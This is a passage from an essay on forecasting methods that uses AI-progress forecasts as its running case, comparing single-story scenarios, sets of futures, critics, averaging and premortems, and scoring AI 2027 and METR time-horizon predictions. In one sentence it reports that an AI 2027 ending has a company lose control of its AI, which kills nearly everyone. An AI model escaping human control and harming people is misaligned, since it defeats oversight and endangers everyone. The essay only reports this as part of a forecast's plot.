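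In this model, however, "bias" means only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate how likely change is. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random scatter pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. Most psychologists would say that a lesson that corrects overconfidence removes a bias, but the model counts it as removing noise. The results are therefore compatible with training having worked by making people less overconfident.

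Even after training, people greatly overestimated the chance of change. Change happened on only about 19% of the questions. The model's estimates imply that untrained people working alone gave it an average chance of about 38%, and that training lowered this only to about 37%. On the 0-to-2 scale, untrained people scored 0.42 and trained people 0.38. Answering 19% every time would have scored better, at about 0.30, although nobody knew the 19% rate in advance.

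These forecasters overestimated change, like the experts in Tetlock's earlier project. Vivid scenarios of upheaval would therefore probably have increased their bias, while a critic who always argued that little would change would have reduced it. Satopää and colleagues didn't analyse scenario training separately and had no devil's advocates to study, so their results don't show that either method removes bias.

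The distinction between noise and bias also matters for teams that average their forecasts. Averaging removes much of the noise but none of the shared bias, so reducing each person's noise improves a team's average less than it improves one person's forecast, and correcting a shared bias is more valuable. However, the model could easily count some systematic errors as noise, such as those of someone who overestimates change in one region and underestimates it in another.

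### Giving language models the same instructions

Language models make it easy to test many instructions on the same questions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. The table shows how some of the variations changed the average Brier score. The paper uses the halved score, so its figures are doubled here. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

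| Added instruction | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.028 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.022 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.018 |
| Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.016 |
| Imagine different scenarios in which it does or doesn't happen | −0.014 |
| Check your own reasoning for mistakes | −0.008 |
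| Simulate a debate | −0.006 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select the best | +0.066 |

The main analysis found only one reliable effect in this table, the harm in the last row. A simpler analysis also found reliable gains from the two instructions about base rates and similar cases, but it treated four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence. The scenario instruction did better than the debate by 0.008, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02 either way, so the difference is too small to favour either.

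The harmful instruction resembles the multiple-scenario method, except that the model picks one of its proposed answers at the end. A forecaster with several futures should weigh them all. Picking one seems to have made the models too bold. Their forecasts averaged 17.5 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the plain request. Imagining different scenarios didn't make them more cautious, since those forecasts averaged 14.7 points from 50%.

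Schoenegger and colleagues then tried longer instructions on the same four models and two more that reason at length before answering. One set, written by expert human forecasters, worsened scores by 0.046. The model had to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event assuming each was true, and then settle on final odds. The average forecast under these instructions was 50%, while each model's average across all the instructions was between about 41% and 45%.

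This may be because the instructions don't include estimating how likely the related statements are, or considering what would follow if they were false. In the four-futures table for the METR question, the "accelerates" future gives a 90% chance of "yes" but has a weight of only a fifth in the forecast. Without that weight, a model could easily give too much importance to a future just because it had thought about it. Combining the scenario instruction with imagining success and failure made no reliable difference.

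These results may not carry over to people, or even to current models, which are much more capable and may consider alternatives without being told to. A model that writes both sides of a debate in one answer also isn't much like a colleague who disagrees. The 2024 models had no way to look anything up, so they couldn't respond to an objection by finding new evidence.

New evidence does seem to help. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 past events, with and without tools for searching news published up to the forecast date. All 12 did better with the tools. With them, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third (lower is better), while without them it stayed about the same. Letting models keep notes from their earlier forecasts improved only six models' scores. The experiment didn't compare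 imagining several futures with criticising one forecast, but it suggests that a critic is more useful when an objection leads someone to check a fact.

Both methods also require someone to guess what a forecast depends on, either to build the futures or to choose which assumptions to attack. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that models are bad at guessing this about their own forecasts. The researchers asked models to predict the factual questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree, then compared these with the actual disagreements. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had randomly shuffled the items between them. For one college basketball game, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts disagreed about facts such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier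 game.

Reber and colleagues got a fuller list by having a model forecast the same event many times and comparing the answers in pairs. For the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61% of the distinct disagreements that nine did. A human team could do something similar by having several people forecast the METR question alone and write down their reasons. The team could then build its imagined futures or its criticism around the points where they differ. The experiment didn't measure whether this makes forecasts more accurate. Comparing forecasts also can't reveal an assumption that everyone shares, such as that METR will have tasks long enough to measure a 200-hour horizon.

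## How have one-future and several-future forecasts of AI turned out?

The best-known detailed forecast of AI's near future is *AI 2027*, a story that the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published in April 2025. Critics attacked it at length, and the dates of many of its predictions have now passed. The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions and changed its views several times. This is a good case of people arguing against a single forecast of AI, though nobody designed it as an experiment.

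### One story with two endings

In 2021 the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI's progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*.) The earlier post is some evidence of skill, but many people wrote about AI's future in 2021, and readers mostly hear again from the ones who guessed well.

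*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Its AI takes over programming in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and is far better than people at nearly everything by the end of the year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and loses control of its AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone; in the other, it slows down and people stay in control. The endings split only in late 2027, so every prediction that has come due appears in both, and *AI 2027* can be scored as a single future.

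*AI 2027* was meant to make claims definite enough to turn out wrong, and writing out the whole picture was also expected to reveal missed questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also use the story to adjust their forecasts. They check whether events are following roughly the same path, estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, and shift their forecasts earlier or later to match. This works less well with four futures, because events could be running at half the speed of one and twice the speed of another.

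AI 2027 used dates that differed from its writers' median estimates. In the story, an AI outdoes the best human programmers in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median for this was 2030, and the team's timeline model gave December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected it to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

The story has human-level AI arriving close to the mode, the most likely date. The median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived, is later because AI could easily arrive decades late but can't arrive before today. Many readers seem to have missed the distinction. In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had to explain that they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

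### How the dated predictions fared

This table compares some of the story's predictions with what happened. Most of it comes from the authors' own gradings, and the September 2026 revenue comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | 74.5% |
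| A leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| The leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0–2 months among US companies |
| Annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
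| The best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months behind on one index, which may understate the gap |
| China combines its AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| The leading company secure against criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | The authors think not |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the story's pace. OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example of how such a figure works. It was $300 billion when the story came out and took about six months to reach a level that a company in the story reached in two, so by this measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their overall estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

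Those figures depend a lot on which predictions are counted and how they are weighted. If each of the 15 numerical predictions in the February grading counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, so the grading averaged by category instead and got between 58% and 66%. The August grading dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where the story had done badly. That is a sensible way to measure the current pace, but it would make the story look more accurate than it was if used to judge its whole record.

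Small changes in pace also move the dates by months. The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 90% of the story's pace, it would begin in March 2027. At 65%, it would take 32 months and begin in December 2027, and at 60% it would begin in March 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on pace. Some deserve credit, such as the prediction that AI agents able to order food or manage a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find users, which is roughly what happened. Others were easy, such as an account of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules, which the authors admit was already true when they published it.

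In the August grading, the forecast was furthest off on how much the public would care about AI. The survey the authors had chosen as their measure showed no increase. They think AI had obviously become more prominent anyway, and wonder whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but forecasts are hard to prove wrong if forecasters can choose a new measure after seeing the result.

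There is less evidence about another well-known single-future forecast, the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight of its major predictions and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that AI models anyone can download would fade away.

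### The critic and the curve

*AI 2027* rested partly on a model that extended METR's time horizon until AI could do any programming job. In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) went through the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

Much of the critique concerned superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. In the version that the authors used, each doubling took 10% less time. If the first takes d months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

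d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, from two starting points.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
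| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |

Starting from a horizon 60 times shorter delays the forecast date by about 30 months if growth is steady, but by only about 7 if it is superexponential. So a forecaster who assumes superexponential growth gets an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. That is a serious objection if the reasons for assuming such growth are weak, as titotal thought they were.

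Some people who accepted the criticism still wanted to use the model. *The practical value of flawed models* (2025) defends acting on imperfect models, although its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying this one.

titotal was a sincere dissenter in Nemeth's sense, not an assigned critic. Lifland read the article before publication and had released an updated model earlier that month. titotal thought that it dealt with some of the objections but that most of them still stood.

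At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model with a new one that still relied on METR's time horizons. By August 2026 they were calling this reliance a huge weakness. Nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, and people who disagreed about superexponential growth could get vastly different dates from the same data.

They therefore added two other ways of setting the date and gave the most weight to one based on coding uplift, the number of times faster programmers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers at an uplift of 20. The number of months left is then

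5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21

which gives May 2028. If the doubling takes 3.5 months, the date moves to November 2027. These inputs are also guesses, but a survey or an experiment can at least check the first two.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. But he had supplied the guesses for all of them, so the agreement could partly reflect his overall sense of how fast AI was moving.

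### Did events favour the critic?

AI time horizons appear to have grown more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project noted in February 2026 that a typical path from its original model that matched the speed of *AI 2027* would reach an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of the year. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% horizon among public models at about 27 hours in November, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Todd thought in October that the 80% horizon was on course to reach about 6 hours by the end of the year. That would be a twentieth of the length on the *AI 2027* path, or about 16 months behind it at the current rate of doubling.

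Unreleased models may well do better, and up to the end of 2025 the original forecasting model had tracked the 80% horizon almost exactly. The forecasters had also published a steeper curve by mistake, and actual progress was about two thirds as fast as that curve predicted. Superexponential and exponential curves can look much the same for a year before they separate, so titotal's objection was worth making before there was enough data to settle it.

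The gap is even wider on real work. Naam calculates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario, at 80% reliability, are 111 times those OpenAI found internally and 114 times those Google found.

The criticism has so far held up less well on the dates. The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, for several reasons, and then moved earlier again. The table gives their median dates for an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The first two columns come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the third comes from the August update.

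| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from faster growth in METR's time horizons and from impressive new models. In August, Lifland wrote that his old 2030 median now looked better than the original model's date of December 2028. He had suspected that the model had undiscovered flaws, and he was glad he had pushed his forecast later to account for them.

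Three months later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a harder milestone, AI able to replace a company's human researchers, to be reached in 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

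Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. But *AI 2027* predicted progress on time horizons well over a year too early.

The November estimate also counted against the improved model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August version gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. A 4% forecast of something that then happens has a Brier score of 1.84, close to the worst possible. After the critics and the authors had spent more than a year finding flaws in the modelling, the model was still overconfident, this time in the opposite direction.

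But the score depends on METR's estimate being right. If the actual speed-up was at the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the 4% forecast would have scored almost perfectly. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate that changed the forecast most.

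In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have reacted too strongly. Tadepalli largely accepts METR's findings but points out that they cover only the automation of AI research. They provide no new evidence on whether AI will struggle in other fields, for example because companies can't easily collect data on other kinds of work. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

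AI has not yet replaced programmers or researchers at any leading company, so nobody can score the forecasts of when it will. If it happens in 2027, AI 2027 will have been close, and its authors will have revised their forecasts in the wrong direction during 2025. If it happens in 2032, Lifland's forecast from the start of 2026 will look best. titotal's criticism of the curve could be correct in either case.

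A change in August will also make the forecasts harder to score. They now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without, for example, government action to slow it down. This separates a technical question from a political one. But if governments do intervene and the AI arrives late, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

### Sets of futures without probabilities

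Organisations that publish several futures have avoided these embarrassments, mostly because they haven't said how likely each future is. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five futures in 2025. In one, AI progress levels off, and in another, AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. The other three involve an arms race, a few dominant companies, and international diplomacy.

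These five futures differ in politics as well as technology, so more than one could come true. An arms race between the United States and China could happen with fast or slow AI progress, and so could dominance by a few companies. To score the set, a forecaster would first have to rewrite the futures so that exactly one could happen, then assign each a probability.

The OECD's four futures for 2030 come closer to this because they all concern the speed of progress. The OECD treats all four as plausible. If a reader takes this to mean 25% each, the Brier score will be 0.75 whichever one happens, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the question. Judging the OECD by that score would be a little unfair, since it never gave those probabilities.

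It may also be hard to agree on which future has happened. The current growth in METR's time horizons is an acceleration relative to the 2019 to 2025 trend, but may be mostly a continuation of the faster trend since 2024. A forecaster would need to choose the measure, the starting trend and the boundaries between futures in advance.

The UK government's five scenarios also lack probabilities. One can score the forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's workshop, but so few people answered each question that the scores will depend as much on who attended as on the scenarios.

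One can still check whether these sets left out what happened. Every set that includes fast progress has covered 2026 reasonably well so far, but this is a weak test because a set that runs from stagnation to takeoff covers almost any speed. *AI 2027* made a definite claim about what China would do by mid-2026 and got it wrong, a mistake that a think tank can't make if its scenarios include both an arms race and diplomacy.

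### Months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested argument on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people: 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on AI and other risks. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, and finally argued in mixed teams. The organisers paid participants for making good forecasts and giving persuasive reasons.

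Superforecasters and AI experts exchanged arguments for months, but few changed their minds, and the two groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the median AI expert's was 3%, about eight times as high.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. If argument reliably moved forecasts towards the truth, at least one group should have moved much further, since they can't both be close to it.

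The 2022 tournament also included AI questions whose outcomes are now known, so those forecasts can be scored, unlike the ones for 2100. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the institute's own 2025 follow-up.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
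| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% would have Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, much worse than the 0.50 for a forecast of 50%. But nearly all four questions would resolve the same way in a period of fast progress, so the errors are closer to one surprise than to four. Across all the subjects the follow-up scored, including other kinds of risk, the two groups were about equally accurate. The follow-up also found no link between how well people forecast the near future and how worried they were about the distant future.

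The tournament had no group that forecast without debating, so it can't show whether discussion made the AI forecasts better or worse. Both groups made the same large error after several months of organised, paid debate.

### Which way the errors ran

Todd, who has written about AI forecasts since early 2025, reviewed 18 months of them in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because it predicted only somewhat faster progress than occurred, when nearly everyone else predicted slower progress.

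Todd's own forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

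Forecasts about research mathematics were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%.

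METR's measurements support Todd on the work they cover, which is mostly software. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. By November the longest 50% horizon had also passed Cotra's January median for the end of the year. At the current rate, that horizon will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still below her 80th percentile of 40. Her range therefore looks more sensible now than it did to her in March, when the estimate for one new model had jumped to 12 hours.

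The doubling rate also barely changed in any of the variations ErnestScribbler ran. But that analysis couldn't test whether the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which could change the rate. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a reason not to assume that forecasts about office work were equally wrong.

People have also overestimated AI recently. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the world view behind *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development. But the same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Todd adds that most people, himself included, correctly expected that AI would not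 have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

One of Todd's explanations for his mistakes is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. He had thought of the right future but given it too little weight. Cotra did much the same in January 2026, when she raised her median because the recent trend was faster, but only from just under 20 hours to 24. Writing a longer account of each future wouldn't necessarily have helped either of them decide which trend to believe.

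Forecasting a point halfway between the two trends was also defensible. If both had seemed equally likely, that forecast would have been wrong whichever one continued, but by less than the full gap between them. Todd's mistake looks obvious now that the faster trend has continued for nearly two years.

### Why the records don't identify the better method

*AI 2027* predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, and the published sets of futures can't be scored at all. This doesn't show that one detailed story beats both organised argument and sets of futures, because the people who wrote *AI 2027* already expected AI to move quickly, and it did. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same people using the same method would have been badly wrong, and the superforecasters would have been more accurate.

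The forecasts also come from different years and address different questions. Participants in the persuasion tournament answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while *AI 2027* appeared after more than two years of further progress. The tournament asked for probabilities on fixed test scores, *AI 2027* gave a single path without a probability for each event, and the OECD described several futures for 2030.

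Even within the AI Futures Project, several things changed along with the method. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the team wrote a story, received a long critique, built a new model, added two more ways of setting dates, took on a new forecaster and saw METR's evidence from Anthropic. New data about AI seems to have changed their forecasts more than criticism did. The April revision rested mainly on new time horizons and the November one on METR's assessment, and neither was a response to someone pointing out a flaw in the reasoning.

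The team also considered other futures in private. By August 2026 each author had a range of dates. Lifland's ran from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th, which is compatible with nearly every scenario that the OECD or the Centre for Future Generations has described. The published story was only one of the futures the team considered, so its record doesn't show how well they would have forecast if they had considered just one.

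## How can both methods be applied to one AI question?

Two exercises that combine criticism with a search for alternatives are quick enough to try on a single AI forecast. In one, people assume their first estimate is wrong, make a second, and average the two. In the other, called a premortem, a team assumes its plan has failed and explains why.

### Averaging two guesses from one person

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. They then unexpectedly asked for a second set of dates. About half simply answered again. The rest saw their first answers and followed four steps: assume the answer is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give a new one. The first three steps resemble devil's advocacy, but the fourth requires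 the critic to offer another answer.

The second estimate can be less accurate than the first and still improve the average. Suppose the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 110. Any second estimate between 70 and 110 will make the average more accurate than the first estimate. The second estimate can be almost three times as far off as the first if it errs in the opposite direction, but it has to be closer to the truth if it errs in the same direction.

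| Second estimate | Improvement from averaging it with the first | How often the two fell on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person simply answers again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person follows the four steps | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| A different person's first answer | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Averaging made 36 of the 50 students who followed the four steps more accurate and 12 less accurate.

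The advantage of the four steps over simply answering again may come from how Herzog and Hertwig measured it. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students who simply answered again repeated their first date about 20% of the time, while those who used the four steps did so less than 1% of the time. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. If a fifth of the improvements are zero and the rest divide fairly evenly into gains and losses, the median is zero, even if the gains are much bigger than the losses. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply answered again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years.

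Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that a measure can reasonably reflect people's reluctance to change their answers, because that reluctance is real. But they accepted that the extra benefit of the four steps depends on the measure. Both sides agree that averaging helps, but it is much less clear that the self-criticism adds anything.

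Other experiments had people make their second estimate from the viewpoint of someone they often disagree with. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* reports five experiments with 6,425 adults in which this made the average of the two estimates more accurate. A reanalysis found no improvement. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* offers an explanation. In its three experiments with 2,884 people, the technique improved accuracy on hard questions but reduced it on easy ones.

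The technique also backfires when the second estimate is likely to move in the wrong direction, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020). Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020) found in *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* that, on questions answered with a percentage, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, it did much worse when the true answer was close to 0% or 100%.

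This could be a problem for a forecast of 10%, because there is much more room above it than below. Someone who imagines disagreeing with it will probably pick a higher number. If they pick 40%, the average is 25%, which is an improvement only if the true chance is above 17.5%.

When another person is available, asking them is usually better than guessing again. In three guessing competitions with 1.2 million observations in total, averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

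### Explaining a failure that hasn't happened

In a premortem, a leader tells the team that its plan has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader then uses the list to improve the plan. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* contrasts this with the usual critique, in which people discuss what might go wrong rather than assume the plan has already failed.

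Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. He described the result as people becoming 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers only counted the reasons and didn't check whether they were any good.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the premortem on 178 university students, who assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu in one of five ways. Collins reports that imagining the plan's failure, as the premortem requires, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

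*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar effect in 53 students who assessed a university's plan to make people change their passwords after a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups lost no more confidence than individuals.

These experiments measured confidence, which the premortem would probably lower even if people learned nothing. In a premortem, people explain an imagined failure, so explanation bias alone could make the failure seem more likely. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan was too optimistic.

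There is better evidence that premortems help people find things they have missed. In an experiment that Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams of four to six experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The case was based on a real project, so judges knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that did a premortem found more of those problems than teams that brainstormed. The 101 participants formed only about twenty teams, but this is one of the few tests that compared the risks people identified with what really happened.

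The results for forecasts are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes four studies with 2,345 people, two of which involved predictions about basketball and fantasy football. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, which gives a forecaster no reason to change the forecast. People were no more likely to do something about the failure, such as research the question or update their prediction.

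Looking for too many reasons can also be a mistake. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, Jørgensen asked 50 Polish software developers to estimate how long a project would take. Those who named only the most important risk gave a median estimate of 316 hours. Those who did a longer analysis, listing about four risks each, gave a median of 200. Four companies that had already built the software took a median of about 700 hours. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but more work on risks also went with more optimism in Jørgensen's three other experiments.

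One explanation is that people name the most serious risks first, so the last one they think of before estimating is fairly minor. In Jørgensen's longer analyses, 15 developers rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated their last risk that way. Someone doing a premortem on a forecast could stop after two or three good reasons, or go back to the most serious one before giving a probability.

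### One question and three forecasts

Suppose the question is whether METR will report, by 31 December 2027, a 50% time horizon of at least 1,000 hours for a public model. At the current pace, the horizon would be about 350 hours by then and wouldn't reach 1,000 until June 2028. The doubling time would have to fall almost immediately from 3.6 months to about 2.6 for the answer to be "yes". A forecaster starts by giving "yes" a 10% probability.

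The forecaster then considers four futures, using the normalised weights from the earlier example in which the raw weights added up to 130%. The chances of "yes" are invented.

| Future | Weight | Chance of "yes" in that future | Points added to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 23% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Steady progress | 38.5% | 10% | 3.8 |
| Faster progress | 27% | 50% | 13.5 |
| AI-driven research speed-up | 11.5% | 90% | 10.4 |

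The total is about 28%. The original 10% equals the chance of "yes" under steady progress, so the forecaster may have been thinking only of that future. Nearly all of the increase comes from the two futures with faster progress.

Part of that increase is suspect. Before writing about the futures, the forecaster in the earlier example would have given them weights of 25%, 50%, 20% and 5%, which produce a total of 20%. So ten points of the increase come from considering other futures, and eight come from the higher weights the forecaster gave the faster futures after writing about them.

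Suppose the forecaster has a critic instead. A critic who looks only for reasons to doubt rapid progress will find plenty. For example, METR would need tasks that take people months, and it might not test every strong model. The forecaster lowers the estimate to 5%. A critic who has to argue both sides would add that the doubling time has already fallen from about seven months to 3.6, so it could plausibly fall again. After hearing both sides, the forecaster might end up at 7% or 15%.

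The critic's instructions therefore matter a lot, and they are easy to get wrong when a forecast is low. A 10% forecast is mostly a prediction of "no", so the critic should argue for "yes". A critic who thinks the job is to be sceptical about AI will argue for "no" instead, and make the forecaster more certain of what they already believed.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
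|---|---|---|
| 5% (one-sided critic) | 1.81 | 0.005 |
| 10% (original) | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 28% (four futures) | 1.04 | 0.16 |

The example shows how each method can move a forecast, but not which method is more accurate, because the numbers are invented. Of the three forecasts, 28% has the best expected score if the true chance is above 19%, 5% has the best if it is below 7.5%, and the original 10% has the best if it is in between.

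### A sequence that uses both

A forecaster could combine the two methods in five steps. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, and the order is inferred from what went wrong in other experiments.

| Step | Evidence that it improves accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start from a base rate | Fairly good: the tournament's probability lesson included it, though alongside other advice |
| Work out a few futures | Mixed: a short lesson helped, but giving probabilities to many detailed futures seems to have done harm |
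| Make the weights total 100% | Some: it reduced intelligence analysts' errors on one artificial puzzle |
| Have someone criticise the weights and look for missing futures | None for this use, so this step is an inference |
| Average the result with other people's forecasts | Strong, across many kinds of question |

To set a base rate for the 1,000-hour question, the forecaster could ask how often the growth of time horizons has sped up this much. It has sped up perhaps once or twice since 2019, and this time it would have to do so early in the year, so 10% is a reasonable starting estimate.

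Next, the forecaster should define the futures and give them weights before describing them vividly. The forecaster can then see which weights changed because of the writing, and should return to the earlier ones unless the writing turned up a new fact.

The next step is to normalise the probabilities, but the raw total of 130% is worth recording. Mandel and colleagues describe earlier research on general-knowledge questions in which averages became substantially more accurate when researchers gave more weight to people whose own probabilities were more consistent with one another. A team could use raw totals to weight its forecasters in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried this with AI forecasts.

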